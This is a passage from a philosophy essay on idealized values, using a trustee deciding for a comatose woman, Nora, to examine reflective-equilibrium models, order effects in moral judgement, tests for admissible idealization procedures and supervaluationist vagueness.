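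For example, Nora might judge that she should help a stranger who collapses in the street, and adopt the principle of helping whoever needs it most. She then notices that this principle forbids spending money on the family house, which she had thought was proper. She can give up that spending or amend the principle. The method does not always determine which she should do, and if she amends the principle, she will judge later cases by the amended version.

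#### A model that a computer can run

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned this description into rules exact enough for a computer to follow. The model starts with a fixed pool of sentences about a topic, their negations, and a list of valid arguments connecting them. The person's *commitments*, C, are the sentences she accepts. Her *theory*, T, is a consistent set of principles from the same pool.

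Three measures determine how good a combination of commitments and theory is. *Account*, A, is high when the theory implies the commitments and nothing else. *Systematicity*, S, is high when a few principles have many consequences. *Faithfulness*, F, is high when she has kept her initial commitments, C₀. The overall score is a weighted sum,

Z = αA·A + αS·S + αF·F,

in which the weights add up to 1. In their main examples, Beisbart and colleagues gave account a weight of 0.35, systematicity 0.55 and faithfulness 0.10.

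The person alternates between two steps. She holds her commitments fixed and picks the theory that gives the best score, then holds that theory fixed and picks the best commitments. She stops at a *fixed point*, where neither step changes anything. She always reaches one, because the score never falls and there are finitely many combinations of theory and commitments. A fixed point may not be a *global optimum*, a combination that no other outscores, because each step changes only the theory or only the commitments. The most demanding endpoint is a *full* reflective equilibrium, a global optimum whose theory implies all her commitments and nothing beyond them.

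The sentences in their examples have no content, but one example fits Nora well if we supply some. Suppose she starts with five judgements: she should visit her sister at Christmas, spend some savings on the family house, nurse a destitute aunt, send some savings to famine relief, and help the stranger in the street. "Family first" implies the visit, the house and the aunt, and rules out famine relief. "Need first" implies the aunt, famine relief and the stranger, and rules out the house. The two principles contradict each other but fit her judgements equally well.

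In the run that Beisbart and colleagues describe, she first adopts "need first" and adds the Christmas visit as a separate principle. She gives up the house because her theory now forbids it. She then drops the Christmas principle because the theory is simpler without it, and later stops insisting on the visit, which brings her to a full reflective equilibrium. But at the first step, "family first" with a separate principle about the stranger would have scored just as well, and the corresponding steps would have led her to keep the house and refuse to help the famine victims. Both endpoints are global optima, and the program chooses between them at random.

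In this model, Nora has all her judgements and all the arguments from the start, and at each step she compares every available theory or set of commitments. She chooses at random only when two of them tie. So the model shows that equally good endpoints can exist even for a person who compares options perfectly and never has to wait for an argument. A real person meets arguments one at a time and considers only a few alternatives, so their reflection could go different ways at more points.

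She may also settle on a position that is not the best available. Beisbart and colleagues ran the process from 500 random sets of initial commitments, and 95% of the fixed points were global optima. When they kept their four example cases and varied the weights at random 500 times, the figure was 88%. In the remaining runs, the process stopped although a better position was available, so settling does not guarantee that a person's reflection went as well as it could.

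#### Does the process bring people together?

In 2023 Andreas Freivogel used the model to test an old objection to reflective equilibrium, that people who start with different commitments will not converge. He generated 13,000 random networks of arguments over seven sentences and gave each network two random sets of initial commitments, making 26,000 starting positions. He put more weight on account (0.55) and less on systematicity (0.35) than the earlier examples had, because those settings produced full equilibria more often.

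Of the starting positions, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium. About 77% of these each led to the same equilibrium every time. The other 23% could each lead to different equilibria, even though the person began with the same commitments and arguments. The 23% is the important figure for Nora because it concerns a single person, so a difference in starting points can't explain the different results.

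Two people with different commitments converged less often. Among the 2,444 pairs in which each person had exactly one possible full equilibrium, 648 pairs, or about 27%, reached the same one. Freivogel also used a looser test, which counts two positions as compatible if a person could accept both without contradiction. Reflection raised the share of compatible pairs from 7% to 31%, but it also made 17% of the initially compatible pairs incompatible.

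He takes these results as fairly good news for the method, because it promotes agreement without guaranteeing it. They are less encouraging for someone who needs unanimity. Two compatible Noras may agree only in that one endorses famine relief and the other has no opinion about it, but the rule requires both to endorse it.

Freivogel then tried every possible starting position in 30 of the networks. In a typical network, about 870 starting positions reached a full equilibrium, and they led to only 22 different endpoints. But in every network each sentence was accepted at some endpoint and denied at another, so a trustee who admitted all the endpoints would find no sentence on which they agreed. She has no reason to admit that many for one person, though, because most of the starting positions belong to people quite unlike Nora. When Freivogel looked at single starting positions, the possible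 endpoints disagreed about every sentence in only 8 of 30,879 cases.

It is uncertain how far these figures apply to real people. Seven sentences are very few, and adding more would create more chances for ties. The random sentences also lack the shared background that makes Nora's various idealizations similar. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, have since examined the original model and three variants over a much broader range of weights and starting points. Using a different model, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, found it surprisingly hard for a community to converge on a small number of equilibria, even though every member was certain to reach one and many constraints governed their deliberation. The models define convergence differently, but neither supports the hope that careful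 reflection will lead everyone to the same equilibrium.

### Order effects in philosophers' judgements

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, tested whether the order of cases affects the judgments of people practised at moral reasoning. They compared professional philosophers with academics from other fields and people outside universities. Participants judged pairs of hypothetical cases in one order or the other.

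One pair of cases came from the trolley problem, in which a runaway vehicle is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, someone can stop it only by pushing a person into its path. Among the philosophers, 54% rated the two actions as morally equivalent when they saw Switch first, and 73% did so when they saw Push first. The shift was about as large in the other groups, and it was no smaller among the 91 philosophers with doctorates who specialised in ethics or claimed competence in it (50% and 75%).

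The effect comes mostly from judgements about Switch. People who have just condemned pushing tend to judge flipping the switch more harshly, while people who have just accepted flipping the switch rarely become more tolerant of pushing. So the cause may be a wish to treat similar cases alike, which is a virtue in moral reasoning and the aim of reflective equilibrium. A person who values consistency will carry her first verdict over to the second case, so her verdicts depend on which case she considers first.

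#### When philosophers stop to reflect

More familiar cases or more careful thought might remove the effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested this in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. They recruited from departments they had not contacted for the first study. Some participants saw Push, and others saw Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into the vehicle's path.

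| Pair of cases | Rated equivalent when Switch came first | Rated equivalent when Switch came second |
|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |

These percentages combine philosophers and non-philosophers. Because the order was random, the first row implies that at least 21% of the respondents would have classified Push and Switch differently if they had seen them in the other order. The true share could be higher, since shifts in opposite directions cancel out. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), the average rating of Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, on opposite sides of the neutral midpoint.

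Half the participants were asked to reflect by considering arguments on both sides and how they would respond if the case were different or described differently. They also had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They spent about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case compared with 49. Reflection also changed their answers, since 39% of them rated the two cases as equivalent, compared with 54% of the others. But it didn't detectably reduce the effect of order, although the study was large enough to detect a fairly modest reduction.

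The effect was no smaller among philosophers who already knew the trolley problem, called themselves experts on it, or said they had held a stable opinion about it beforehand. It looked larger among ethics specialists, with a shift from 26% to 56%, but that subgroup was small and the difference from other philosophers could be due to chance.

In one case from the same questionnaire, order seems to have helped. Participants chose between a safe and a risky plan for saving people from a disaster. When the question described how many would die, 79% of the philosophers chose the risky plan, compared with 32% when an equivalent question described how many would be saved. Respondents then saw a similar disaster with the other wording, and their answers were closer to an even split. Answering the first question seems to have reduced the influence of the new wording. A trustee therefore can't treat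 every order effect as a corruption of judgement, since an earlier case may keep a person from being swayed too much by a later one.

#### What the experiments can tell us about values

Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), who ran their own large study of moral philosophers, note in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* that some experimental philosophers have declared intuitive judgements about cases unreliable because irrelevant factors sway them. Others think this goes too far. Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood point out that someone who answers after each case might have learned something from the first and can reasonably use it. Schwitzgebel replies that specialists are unlikely to learn anything about the trolley problem from one more trolley case. That seems right for the experts, but less convincing for the non-philosophers, few of whom had seen the problem before.

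Regina Rini raised a different puzzle. An expert who has taught these cases for years should be able to remember her answer, whatever order the questions come in. If she works out a new answer each time, perhaps she never had a stable opinion, and philosophers who do have one might be immune to order effects. The second study found no sign of this immunity among those who said their opinions were stable, though Rini doubts that people asked about stability out of context would mean by "stable" what her argument requires.

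For idealization, though, the important question is whether the effect lasts. Each study used a single questionnaire, so the answers came within minutes of the first case. Schwitzgebel agrees that one pair of dilemmas is unlikely to change a philosopher's beliefs for long. He claims instead that such judgements are unstable and may change from one month to the next.

Instability of this kind might disappear over a long reflection. If Nora returns to the trolley a hundred times, in varied orders and moods, the effects of order could largely cancel out. But they could become permanent if she adopts a principle to justify an early verdict and then judges later cases by it. The experimental evidence on whether order affects the principles people accept is conflicting. It concerns the Doctrine of the Double Effect, according to which it is worse to harm someone as a means of saving others than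 as a side effect of saving them. In the first study, 62% of the philosophers who had seen Switch before Push accepted the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. In the second study, the figures were 59% and 62%, with no detectable difference.

The second study is not a decisive refutation, because it included other kinds of cases, half its participants were told to reflect, and only 66 of its philosophers were in conditions close to the original ones. Even so, the evidence that order affects principles is much weaker than the evidence that it affects verdicts on cases. To measure lasting divergence, researchers would have to assign people different orders, ensure that everyone eventually considered the same material, and question them again after months of thinking about it. Nobody has done this, so there is no direct evidence for or against the widening gap in the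 toy model.

### What the trustee can do about it

If order might matter, the trustee has to decide which orders count. She could admit all of them, choose one, take a sample, or let Nora look at the results and judge for herself. Each policy changes the list of options that every idealization endorses.

#### Admit every order

Admitting every order avoids favouring any one of them, but ten arguments have 3,628,800 possible orders, and twenty have more than two billion billion. The number of different verdicts is usually much smaller. In the toy model, which has five arguments for strangers and five for family, half of the 3,628,800 orders lead to one verdict and half to the other, so the trustee gains nothing by considering more than one order from each half.

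Since adding orders can only shorten the list, this policy gives the shortest one. In the toy model, famine relief survives if there are seven arguments for it and three against, but not if there are six and four. If the real Noras behaved like those in rows 3 and 4, the trustee would lose famine relief and keep both the schooling and the house. That loss seems acceptable if the disagreement about famine relief reflects a real division in Nora's values, but harder to accept if the only objection comes from a Nora who heard a set of replies before the arguments they answered.

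The trustee could exclude orders like that one because nobody can follow them. If the ten arguments consist of five claims and five replies, and each reply must come after its claim, 113,400 orders remain. This restriction is easy to defend because it doesn't depend on what anyone concludes, but it leaves many orders in which someone like Nora could still object.

#### Fix one order

Using a single order leaves one ranking instead of millions, and the list is as long as that ranking allows. But whoever chooses the order may also be choosing the result. In the toy model with five arguments on each side, Nora reaches +5 if she hears all the arguments for strangers first and −5 if she hears all the arguments for family first.

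Ordering the arguments by a rule that nobody designed with Nora's savings in mind would at least prevent deliberate steering. The trustee might present them in order of first publication, or draw the order by lot. Chronological order isn't neutral, though, because it gives the oldest traditions an advantage. A lottery is fair to both sides before the draw, but the result still determines which side gets Nora's savings.

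A better version would have Nora hear every argument before she leans either way. In the toy model, this means adding up all the arguments at full strength, so that five against five gives 0 and six against four gives +4, whatever the order. This makes the result order-independent, but only if Nora can suspend judgement completely. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told their reflective participants to think about other versions of each case before answering, and those who knew the trolley problem could probably guess what was coming next. Their first verdicts still influenced their second ones. A helper who only has to predict Nora's conclusion could stipulate that she suspends judgement, but the trustee would then be relying on a Nora with self-command that few people have.

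#### Sample the orders

Testing a random sample of orders takes much less work, and it will probably reveal any large disagreement. If half of all orders lead to an objection, the chance that none of ten random orders does is about 1 in 1,000. If one order in five leads to an objection, as with six arguments against four, that chance is about 11%. If only 1% of orders do, the trustee needs to test about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding an objection.

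The resulting list is therefore at least as long as the list for all orders, and sometimes longer. Two honest trustees with different samples might reach different decisions about the same option. In effect, sampling replaces unanimity with a rule that usually ignores very uncommon objections. How rare an order is depends, like any count of idealizations, on how finely the trustee divides things up, which matters even to someone who welcomes this rule because they think rare orders are mostly strange. For example, splitting one long argument for family into three short ones would make a larger share of the orders begin with family.

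#### Show the person several runs

The remaining policy is to let Nora herself choose. In Gloor's mansion, she could have her copies read the same material in different orders, for example some reading Peter Singer before the blog LessWrong and others the reverse. She could then judge their reports or let one of the copies decide.

The reports would give Nora information that none of the copies had. If she learned that her view of famine relief depends on which argument she heard first, she might trust that view less, or she might notice that one copy never answered a point the other found decisive. The trustee could replace the copies with the Nora who has read the reports, in which case only her ranking counts and the list may grow. If the trustee instead adds this Nora to the admissible set and keeps the copies, their objections still count and the list cannot grow.

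But Nora has to read the reports in some order too. Suppose a report affects her as an argument does in the toy model. She ends at +1 if she reads the report that favours strangers first, and at −1 if she reads the other one first, so her conclusion depends on the order, as the copies' conclusions did. Putting the reports side by side might help, although she will still look at one of them first. Warning her about order effects may do little, since the philosophers who already knew the trolley problem were no less affected than the others.

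The trustee can at least check whether the order matters by having one Nora read the reports in one order and a second Nora read them in the other. If both reach the same verdict on famine relief, the order made no difference to it, and the trustee has better reason to rely on that verdict than either copy alone could give her. If they disagree, she can write up their disagreement and show it to a third Nora, but the third Nora's verdict may depend on whose side she reads first.

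## Tests for admitting or excluding a procedure

A trustee who varies the facts Nora is given, the company she keeps and the order in which she hears arguments soon has far too many versions of Nora to satisfy them all. The trustee needs a better reason than liking their conclusions to count some versions and exclude others. Some philosophers doubt that a subjectivist can have such a reason.

### Enoch's watch

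In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) argues that subjectivists have trouble explaining why a person's attitudes should be idealized. People charge a watch's battery and clean its mechanism because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a watch in good order is more likely to show it correctly. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make the watch wrong, so there would be no reason to charge it. Similarly, if a person's attitudes make things valuable for her, her present attitudes already do so, and it is unclear what improving them would achieve.

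Subjectivists can count people's actual desires, which fits the spirit of their view but gives hopeless answers, such as handing Fred the empty box. Or they can idealize, which gives better answers. But Enoch thinks the natural reason for idealizing is that an idealized person is more likely to get the answers right, and this presupposes right answers that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. He doesn't think better answers are enough to justify idealizing, because one could construct many theories that fit the same answers. He also doesn't think it is justified by the fact that people try to imagine an option more fully when they are unsure about it, because he thinks they do so on the assumption, perhaps wrongly, that there is a real value to detect.

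Enoch's challenge to idealization exempts subjectivists who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value. Sobel points out that many leading defenders of idealization, including Brandt, Lewis and Railton, offered their accounts in that spirit, so the challenge applies to fewer accounts than it seems to.

Sobel's main reply is that idealization can track what each option would really be like, which is an independent fact even if value is not. A woman may want to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible and would be unhappy. On Sobel's view, she wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. Informing her is a way to find out whether she wants the marriage she would actually have.

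This justification supports a fairly narrow boundary. It admits the Nora whose factual mistakes the trustee has corrected, and the vividly informed Nora if the vividness makes her picture of the options more accurate. It gives no reason to remove her attachments. It also gives no reason to prefer one companion or one order of arguments to another, unless one leaves her with a less accurate picture.

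Enoch argued in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* that the reply doesn't rescue idealization. If he is right, then for a subjectivist who isn't proposing to revise the idea of value, the admissible set contains only the person as they are.

The philosopher Dorsey thinks both critics and defenders have overlooked that idealization can play very different roles in a subjectivist theory. He holds that subjectivism requires idealized attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists think. If idealization has several roles, the trustee has to justify each part of a procedure such as "well informed and calm" before admitting it. Correcting Nora's beliefs about the house clarifies her options, but calming her down may favour one of her conflicting attitudes over another, which needs a separate defence.

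### Tracking something independent

The trustee could generalize Sobel's reply and admit a procedure only if it is a reliable guide to something that doesn't depend on the procedure. This test works well for Fred's box and also excludes some kinds of manipulation. Suppose an orator, Bob, could talk Nora into anything. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith considers the idea that persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. Bob's success gives Nora no evidence about whether his message deserves her support.

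But ordinary attachments fail this version of the test. If Nora had grown up in another family, she would have loved a different nephew. A boundary that excluded every such influence would exclude much of what she cares about. It would also miss manipulation that works only because of its content, such as carefully designed propaganda.

A more basic difficulty is that some parts of reflection have no right answer to track. Nora may have to decide how much a simple moral principle should count against her intuitions about cases. She could borrow the standards that work in physics and mathematics, where there are right answers, but Carlsmith asks why they should carry over. If scientists favour simple theories because the truth is often simple, that gives a subjectivist no reason to favour simple values.

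Another reply is that a fully informed person has learned everything the world can teach, so the rest is up to them. Carlsmith has some sympathy with this, but worries about who that person would be. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants a world of tiny mirror-like machines that bounce light in complex patterns. Galaxy Joe says this is a bit like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz, but thinks it probably isn't conscious. He says it would be a ridiculously severe mistake for ordinary Joe to create a world of puppies playing in the grass instead.

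Galaxy Joe would pass any test of accuracy, but the ordinary Joe still can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or become an alien with a human past. Carlsmith notes that we could enlarge a dog's mind in the same way, and that it would be strange to ask a galaxy-brained former Fido whether to euthanize Fido. So the trustee can use an accuracy test as a reason to exclude procedures that leave Nora misinformed, but not to decide which well-informed versions of Nora still speak for her.

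### What the person endorses now

The trustee could rely on Nora's own standards instead. Nora may trust her judgement when she is rested and distrust it when she is angry, and a procedure that respects this seems more her own than a philosopher's list of conditions. Sobel describes a similar view of Rosati's, on which the desires that count are those a person would have under conditions that she finds authoritative, at least when she is sober and aware. The boundary could then differ between people, since a devout man may trust prayer while his sister trusts argument.

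Some people would endorse terrible procedures, though. Carlsmith mentions those who would lock in their beliefs early and never learn the facts, and those who would happily look at a pattern of whirling pixels that reprograms them. Rosati's requirement of sobriety and awareness may exclude the pixels, if awareness includes knowing what they do. But someone then has to decide how aware a person must be, and the more awareness the trustee demands, the more she relies on an idealized Nora instead of the actual one.

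People may also have conflicting views about how to reflect, or views that change with things like the weather or what they ate for breakfast. Even if Nora's views are stable, Carlsmith asks why they should overrule her other attitudes. Harriet's conflicting desires raised the same question. And if Nora's present endorsement settles which procedure is right, she can't be mistaken about it. Yet if she learned that the procedure would make her give up something she cherishes, she might reasonably conclude that the procedure was flawed.

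#### Do people endorse consistency?

Many idealizations make a person's preferences consistent, so it matters whether people accept the rules of consistency when someone explains them. The economist Maurice Allais devised a problem in which people tend to break one of these rules. The version below uses a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with prizes in dollars.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
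|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | 0 | 2,500,000 | 500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 0 |
| Gamble 4 | 0 | 2,500,000 | 0 |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, but gamble 4 to gamble 3. These preferences violate the *sure-thing principle*, an axiom of the statistician Leonard Savage under which people should ignore any outcome that is the same whichever option they choose. Gambles 1 and 2 have the same outcome on tickets 12 to 100, and so do gambles 3 and 4. On the other tickets, gamble 1 is identical to gamble 3, and gamble 2 to gamble 4. So under the principle, anyone who prefers gamble 1 to gamble 2 should prefer gamble 3 to gamble 4.

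Savage broke his own axiom when he first saw Allais's problem, then convinced himself he had made an error. In *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, Dietrich, Staras and Sugden examine that reasoning in light of behavioural economists' claims to identify the underlying preferences of people who violate rules of rationality. If everyone reasoned as Savage did, the trustee could add consistency to Nora's idealization without much worry.

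Slovic and Tversky (1974) found that many people still violate Savage's axiom after being given arguments for it. They had participants choose between gambles that test the axiom, gave them arguments for the choices they had not made, and asked them to choose again. Violating the axiom remained the most common pattern. The sample was small and the gambles were hypothetical, but *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?* reports that violations also persisted after such arguments among 147 people who had a real incentive to choose what they preferred.

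In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked laboratory participants which rules they wanted their decisions to satisfy, and gave them an incentive to answer truthfully. Participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider choices that broke a rule they had accepted. Many wanted to follow the standard rules, and many revised their choices to fit them.

These findings may be compatible. Someone who has just accepted a rule in general terms has a reason to correct a choice that breaks it, while someone who has just made a choice has a reason to resist a rule that it breaks. This is only a conjecture, because the studies differed in other ways, including which rules they covered. But if it is right, Nora could give the trustee different answers about consistency depending on whether the trustee asks about rules or cases first. Choices between lotteries are also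 a limited guide to whether someone would give up a deep attachment to be consistent.

### Self-ratification

The trustee could ask the Nora who comes out of the procedure whether she approves of it, instead of asking the present Nora. A *self-ratifying procedure* is one that the person it produces would approve of. Requiring procedures to be self-ratifying would exclude some bad ones. For example, if Nora's friends argue with her all night and she says the next day that she had been too tired to think, their procedure fails.

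Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would convert her may want to avoid it, so her present attitudes count against the novel. But reading it is self-ratifying, because afterward she would think it had shown her a more compelling way to live.

Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips can also approve of the brainwashing, because it led them to pursue what they now think worth pursuing. Carlsmith concludes that self-ratification is too easy a test to pass.

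A defender could reply that a procedure needs approval from people shaped by other procedures as well as from those it has shaped itself. Suppose there are four procedures. *Facts-only* corrects Nora's mistakes, *long reflection* gives her years to think, *open debate* has her answer critics, and *mind-closing* teaches her to distrust everyone who disagrees with her.

| Procedure Nora has gone through | Procedures she then approves |
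|---|---|
| Facts-only | Facts-only, long reflection |
| Long reflection | Long reflection, open debate |
| Open debate | Long reflection, open debate |
| Mind-closing | Mind-closing |

All four procedures are self-ratifying. Suppose the facts-only Nora endorses the schooling and the house but rejects famine relief, as in row 1 of the earlier table. The Noras who have been through long reflection or open debate endorse all three options, and the mind-closed Nora rejects all three. If the trustee admits every self-ratifying procedure, the mind-closed Nora vetoes all three options.

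The trustee could instead start from facts-only and follow the approvals. The facts-only Nora approves long reflection, and the Nora who has reflected for years approves open debate. No version of Nora reached this way approves mind-closing, so the trustee admits facts-only, long reflection and open debate. The schooling and the house then pass.

A stricter condition requires everyone in the set to approve exactly the procedures in it. Only two sets satisfy this, one containing long reflection and open debate and the other containing mind-closing alone. The first set excludes facts-only because the Noras who have reflected or debated no longer approve it. All three options pass with the first set, but none passes with the second.

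The trustee can't choose between the two sets by approval alone, because both meet the condition perfectly. She could choose reflection and debate because the approvals that start from facts-only lead there, but then she needs a reason to start from facts-only. If Nora already distrusted outsiders, she might start from mind-closing, and she would never leave it.

Small changes in what the Noras approve can also greatly change the results. If the facts-only Nora thought mind-closing was a harmless way to end her doubts, following approvals would admit all four procedures. And if the mind-closed Nora also approved of long reflection, mind-closing would no longer form a set of its own. It satisfies the strict condition only because the people who have been through it reject every other procedure.

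### Approval one step at a time

In a comment under *On the limits of idealized values*, Christiano accepts that not just any self-ratifying idealization will do. He hopes to avoid the problem with "little baby steps each of which ratifies the next." For example, people might first remove the risk of extinction or some destructive conflicts, which would put them in a better position to decide how to continue.

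This test improves on self-ratification because Nora approves each change before it happens. A brainwasher can easily make her grateful afterwards, but would find it harder to get her consent beforehand. The steps also have to be small enough for her to understand what she is approving.

As in Gloor's mansion, small steps can still add up to a large change. Suppose Nora's loyalty to her family starts at 100, and at each stage she accepts any change that lowers it by no more than 2. After 50 steps of 2 it is gone, although the original Nora would have refused to lose it all at once. The trustee could let the original Nora veto any later step, but she might then have to judge changes she can't yet understand.

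Christiano responds by expecting less of the method. He thinks it quickly loses its value once people have taken a few steps and fixed the most obvious and urgent problems. They then face hard questions about which kinds of idealization are best, and eventually about what is good. So the method gives the trustee a reason to admit a few modest improvements, but she can't use it to decide where to draw the boundary after that.

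Carlsmith also concedes that even steps that seem simple are value-laden. A person isn't a single coherent entity, and different processes might balance conflicting desires differently. He compares this to a group, where early changes can fundamentally change who has power. For example, a seemingly harmless step like relieving Nora's constant worrying could change what she cares about. If her worry keeps her attentive to her nephew, a calmer Nora may care less about his schooling before she has heard any argument, and she is the one who approves the next step. Carlsmith still thinks it is reasonable to defer to people improved in this way over our present selves, including on how to continue idealizing.

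### Judging a procedure by its results

A trustee who finds that a procedure has made Nora want to torture cats will probably exclude it, even without knowing where it went wrong. This seems reasonable because Nora's present horror at cruelty is one of her attitudes too, and if a procedure ignores it, the results may no longer reflect her values.

However, excluding a procedure because its result seems monstrous has a bad record. An eighteenth-century slave owner might have thought any version of himself who freed his slaves was monstrous, and so excluded the reflection that would have corrected him. A defender could reply that only the most extreme results should be grounds for exclusion, but the slave owner may have thought this result was extreme.

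The test also lets the trustee rig the result. Leaving out rows 1 and 4 of the table, as one of the earlier trustees did, sends the money to famine relief. A trustee who wants that result can get it by declaring that any Nora who would rather leave the money in the bank is a monster. One who favours the schooling can exclude row 6 by saying the same of any Nora who refuses to educate her nephew. In general, if a trustee excludes every idealization that rejects an option, all the remaining ones will endorse it, so their agreement gives her no new reason to think the option is right.

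Arthur Ripstein, whom Sobel quotes, argues that there are so many possible idealizations that nobody can choose between them without considering their results, and that considering the results relies on an independent standard of practical reason. Enoch and other critics similarly suspect that subjectivists designed their idealizations to give answers they already accepted.

Sobel replies that anyone who wanted to rig the answers would be unlikely to choose a fully informed adviser, because it is so hard to know what such a person would want. The testers in his ice cream example can also work blind. This answers Ripstein when people agree on a purpose, such as an accurate picture of the options. It helps less with choices such as Nora's company, where a blind designer has no agreed purpose to follow.

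The trustee can borrow the idea of a blind test by writing a short list of unacceptable results, unrelated to Nora's savings, before she sees any rankings. She might still change the outcome by accident. If the Nora of row 6 turned out to be indifferent to torture, excluding her would remove the only objection to the schooling. But the trustee would not have chosen the rule to help the nephew.

Carlsmith doubts that many of his idealized selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible. A test that excluded only such extreme cases would therefore rarely exclude anyone. It still matters under the unanimity rule, because even one idealized Nora with that goal could veto every use of the money except buying bricks.

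### Creating values as well as discovering them

Carlsmith considers whether one could determine the right procedure without appealing to the person's attitudes, by appealing to their actual attitudes, or by appealing to their idealized ones. He finds problems with all three. The third is circular, because it selects the procedure the person would choose if idealized, which leaves open how to idealize them. He compares it to defining the best voting procedure as the one that the best voting procedure would select.

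Stopping the circle at some point looks arbitrary. Suppose someone tells him that what is valuable for him is whatever ten copies of him would want after a thousand years of thought, with another ten copies checking each step for a thousand years. He wonders why there aren't a hundred copies, or a billion years, or more copies to check the checkers. These limits would be fine for a process run with limited resources. But this process is supposed to define what is valuable, and he always seems able to improve it by adding another check.

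This leaves the person's idealized values *indeterminate*, or under-defined in Gloor's terms. Carlsmith allows that the procedures might converge, or that people could tolerate some indeterminacy. If his plausible idealized selves all reject brick-eating, spending his resources on it would be a mistake, even if they agree about little else. This resembles the unanimity rule, but he also accepts looser agreement, in which most of the selves agree and a few differ.

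His last objection concerns *passivity*, the habit of treating every choice as an attempt to match a standard set elsewhere. A fully informed woman might believe she should do whatever she would do if she were fully informed. Since she already is, that means doing whatever she actually does, but she is waiting to find out what that is before she acts. She can act only by making a choice that doesn't try to match anything.

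Carlsmith applies this to an idealization he uses himself. He sometimes imagines a ghost of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and replay history with changes. The ghost isn't much cleverer than he is, which is partly why he trusts it. He then lets it make copies of itself, use any technology and invite other people in. The copies can watch over those who try risky changes to their minds. Eventually there is a ghost civilization, which reports back on what it values.

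If he lets this report define what is valuable for him, all the earlier problems return. Ghosts with slightly different starting points might build very different civilizations, and he might regret having tied his values to any of them. He prefers to treat the ghosts as advisers. At first he is strongly inclined to defer to them, but he becomes less confident as they become stranger. Eventually, asking whether they have gone wrong becomes less about discovering something and more about deciding whether to follow them.

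Carlsmith concludes that people must partly create their values, both throughout their reflection and at the end of it. He thinks a person could reject their idealized self even if every procedure led to the same one. When a friend was distressed that his idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend doesn't have to obey that self. Carlsmith admits that he hasn't worked out how such a choice differs from an arbitrary one, but he is moderately optimistic about finding an answer.

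His conclusion fits poorly with the unanimity rule. If the idealized Noras are only advisers, the actual Nora could hear an objection and overrule it. She can't do that while she is in a coma, so the trustee must either obey every objection or overrule some without knowing whether Nora would have done the same.

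## When the boundary itself is vague

A trustee may settle on a good test for admitting procedures and still meet cases where nobody can say whether a procedure passes. Suppose she accepts that Nora may spend some time alone to think before giving her verdict. A day alone is plainly admissible, and one more day could hardly turn someone who speaks for Nora into someone who doesn't. The trustee then seems committed to this argument:

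1. Reflecting alone for one day is admissible.
2. If reflecting alone for *n* days is admissible, so is reflecting alone for *n* + 1 days.
3. Therefore, reflecting alone for 365,250,000 days, or a million years, is admissible.

The conclusion seems false, because a mind that had spent a million years alone would probably have less in common with Nora than her neighbours do. Philosophers call an argument of this form a *sorites*, after the Greek word for a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives a version about age: a one-day-old is a child, and no child stops being one by getting a day older, so a man of 100 is a child.

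The second premise looks like the one to reject. The logician George Boolos observed that in such arguments this premise leads directly to absurd claims. Here, it implies that if one day is admissible, so is a million years. But in standard logic, rejecting the premise means accepting that some particular day is the last admissible one, which is also hard to believe. A stopping rule would set a last day, but only because someone had picked it.

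### Supervaluationism and the unanimity rule

Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, treats vagueness as a deficiency of meaning. The meaning of a vague word settles some cases and leaves others, its *borderline cases*, open. We could complete the meaning by drawing a sharp line through the borderline cases. Many different lines would be acceptable, in the sense that they respect everything already settled. On Fine's theory, called *supervaluationism*, a vague sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable line, false if it is false on every acceptable line, and otherwise neither.

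Suppose the acceptable lines for solitary reflection fall between 10 and 1,000 years. "Five years is admissible" is true, "a million years is admissible" is false, and "a century is admissible" is neither. The second premise of the sorites is false, because every line has a last admissible day just before it. That day differs from line to line, so the trustee doesn't have to name one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some critics find this evasive, because supervaluationists assert that there is a last day and then add that they don't mean there is a sharp threshold.

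Fine's main argument for the theory is that it preserves logical links between unsettled claims. If a blob's colour is on the border between pink and red, it is unsettled whether the blob is pink and unsettled whether it is red. But it is false that the blob is both, because no way of sharpening the two words makes it both. Fine calls such links *penumbral connections*. Nora's idealizations have them too. If the trustee has no reason to prefer hearing P first to hearing Q first, every acceptable line admits either both rows 3 and 4 or neither, even if it is unsettled which.

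Supervaluationism closely resembles the unanimity rule. Supervaluationists ask whether a sentence is true on every acceptable way of drawing the line, and the trustee asks whether every admissible idealization endorses an option. If "admissible" is vague, she can combine the two tests. An option is *determinately permitted* if, wherever the line is acceptably drawn, every idealization inside it endorses the option. Every idealization inside at least one acceptable line must therefore endorse the option, so a trustee who acts only on determinately permitted options is using the widest acceptable set.

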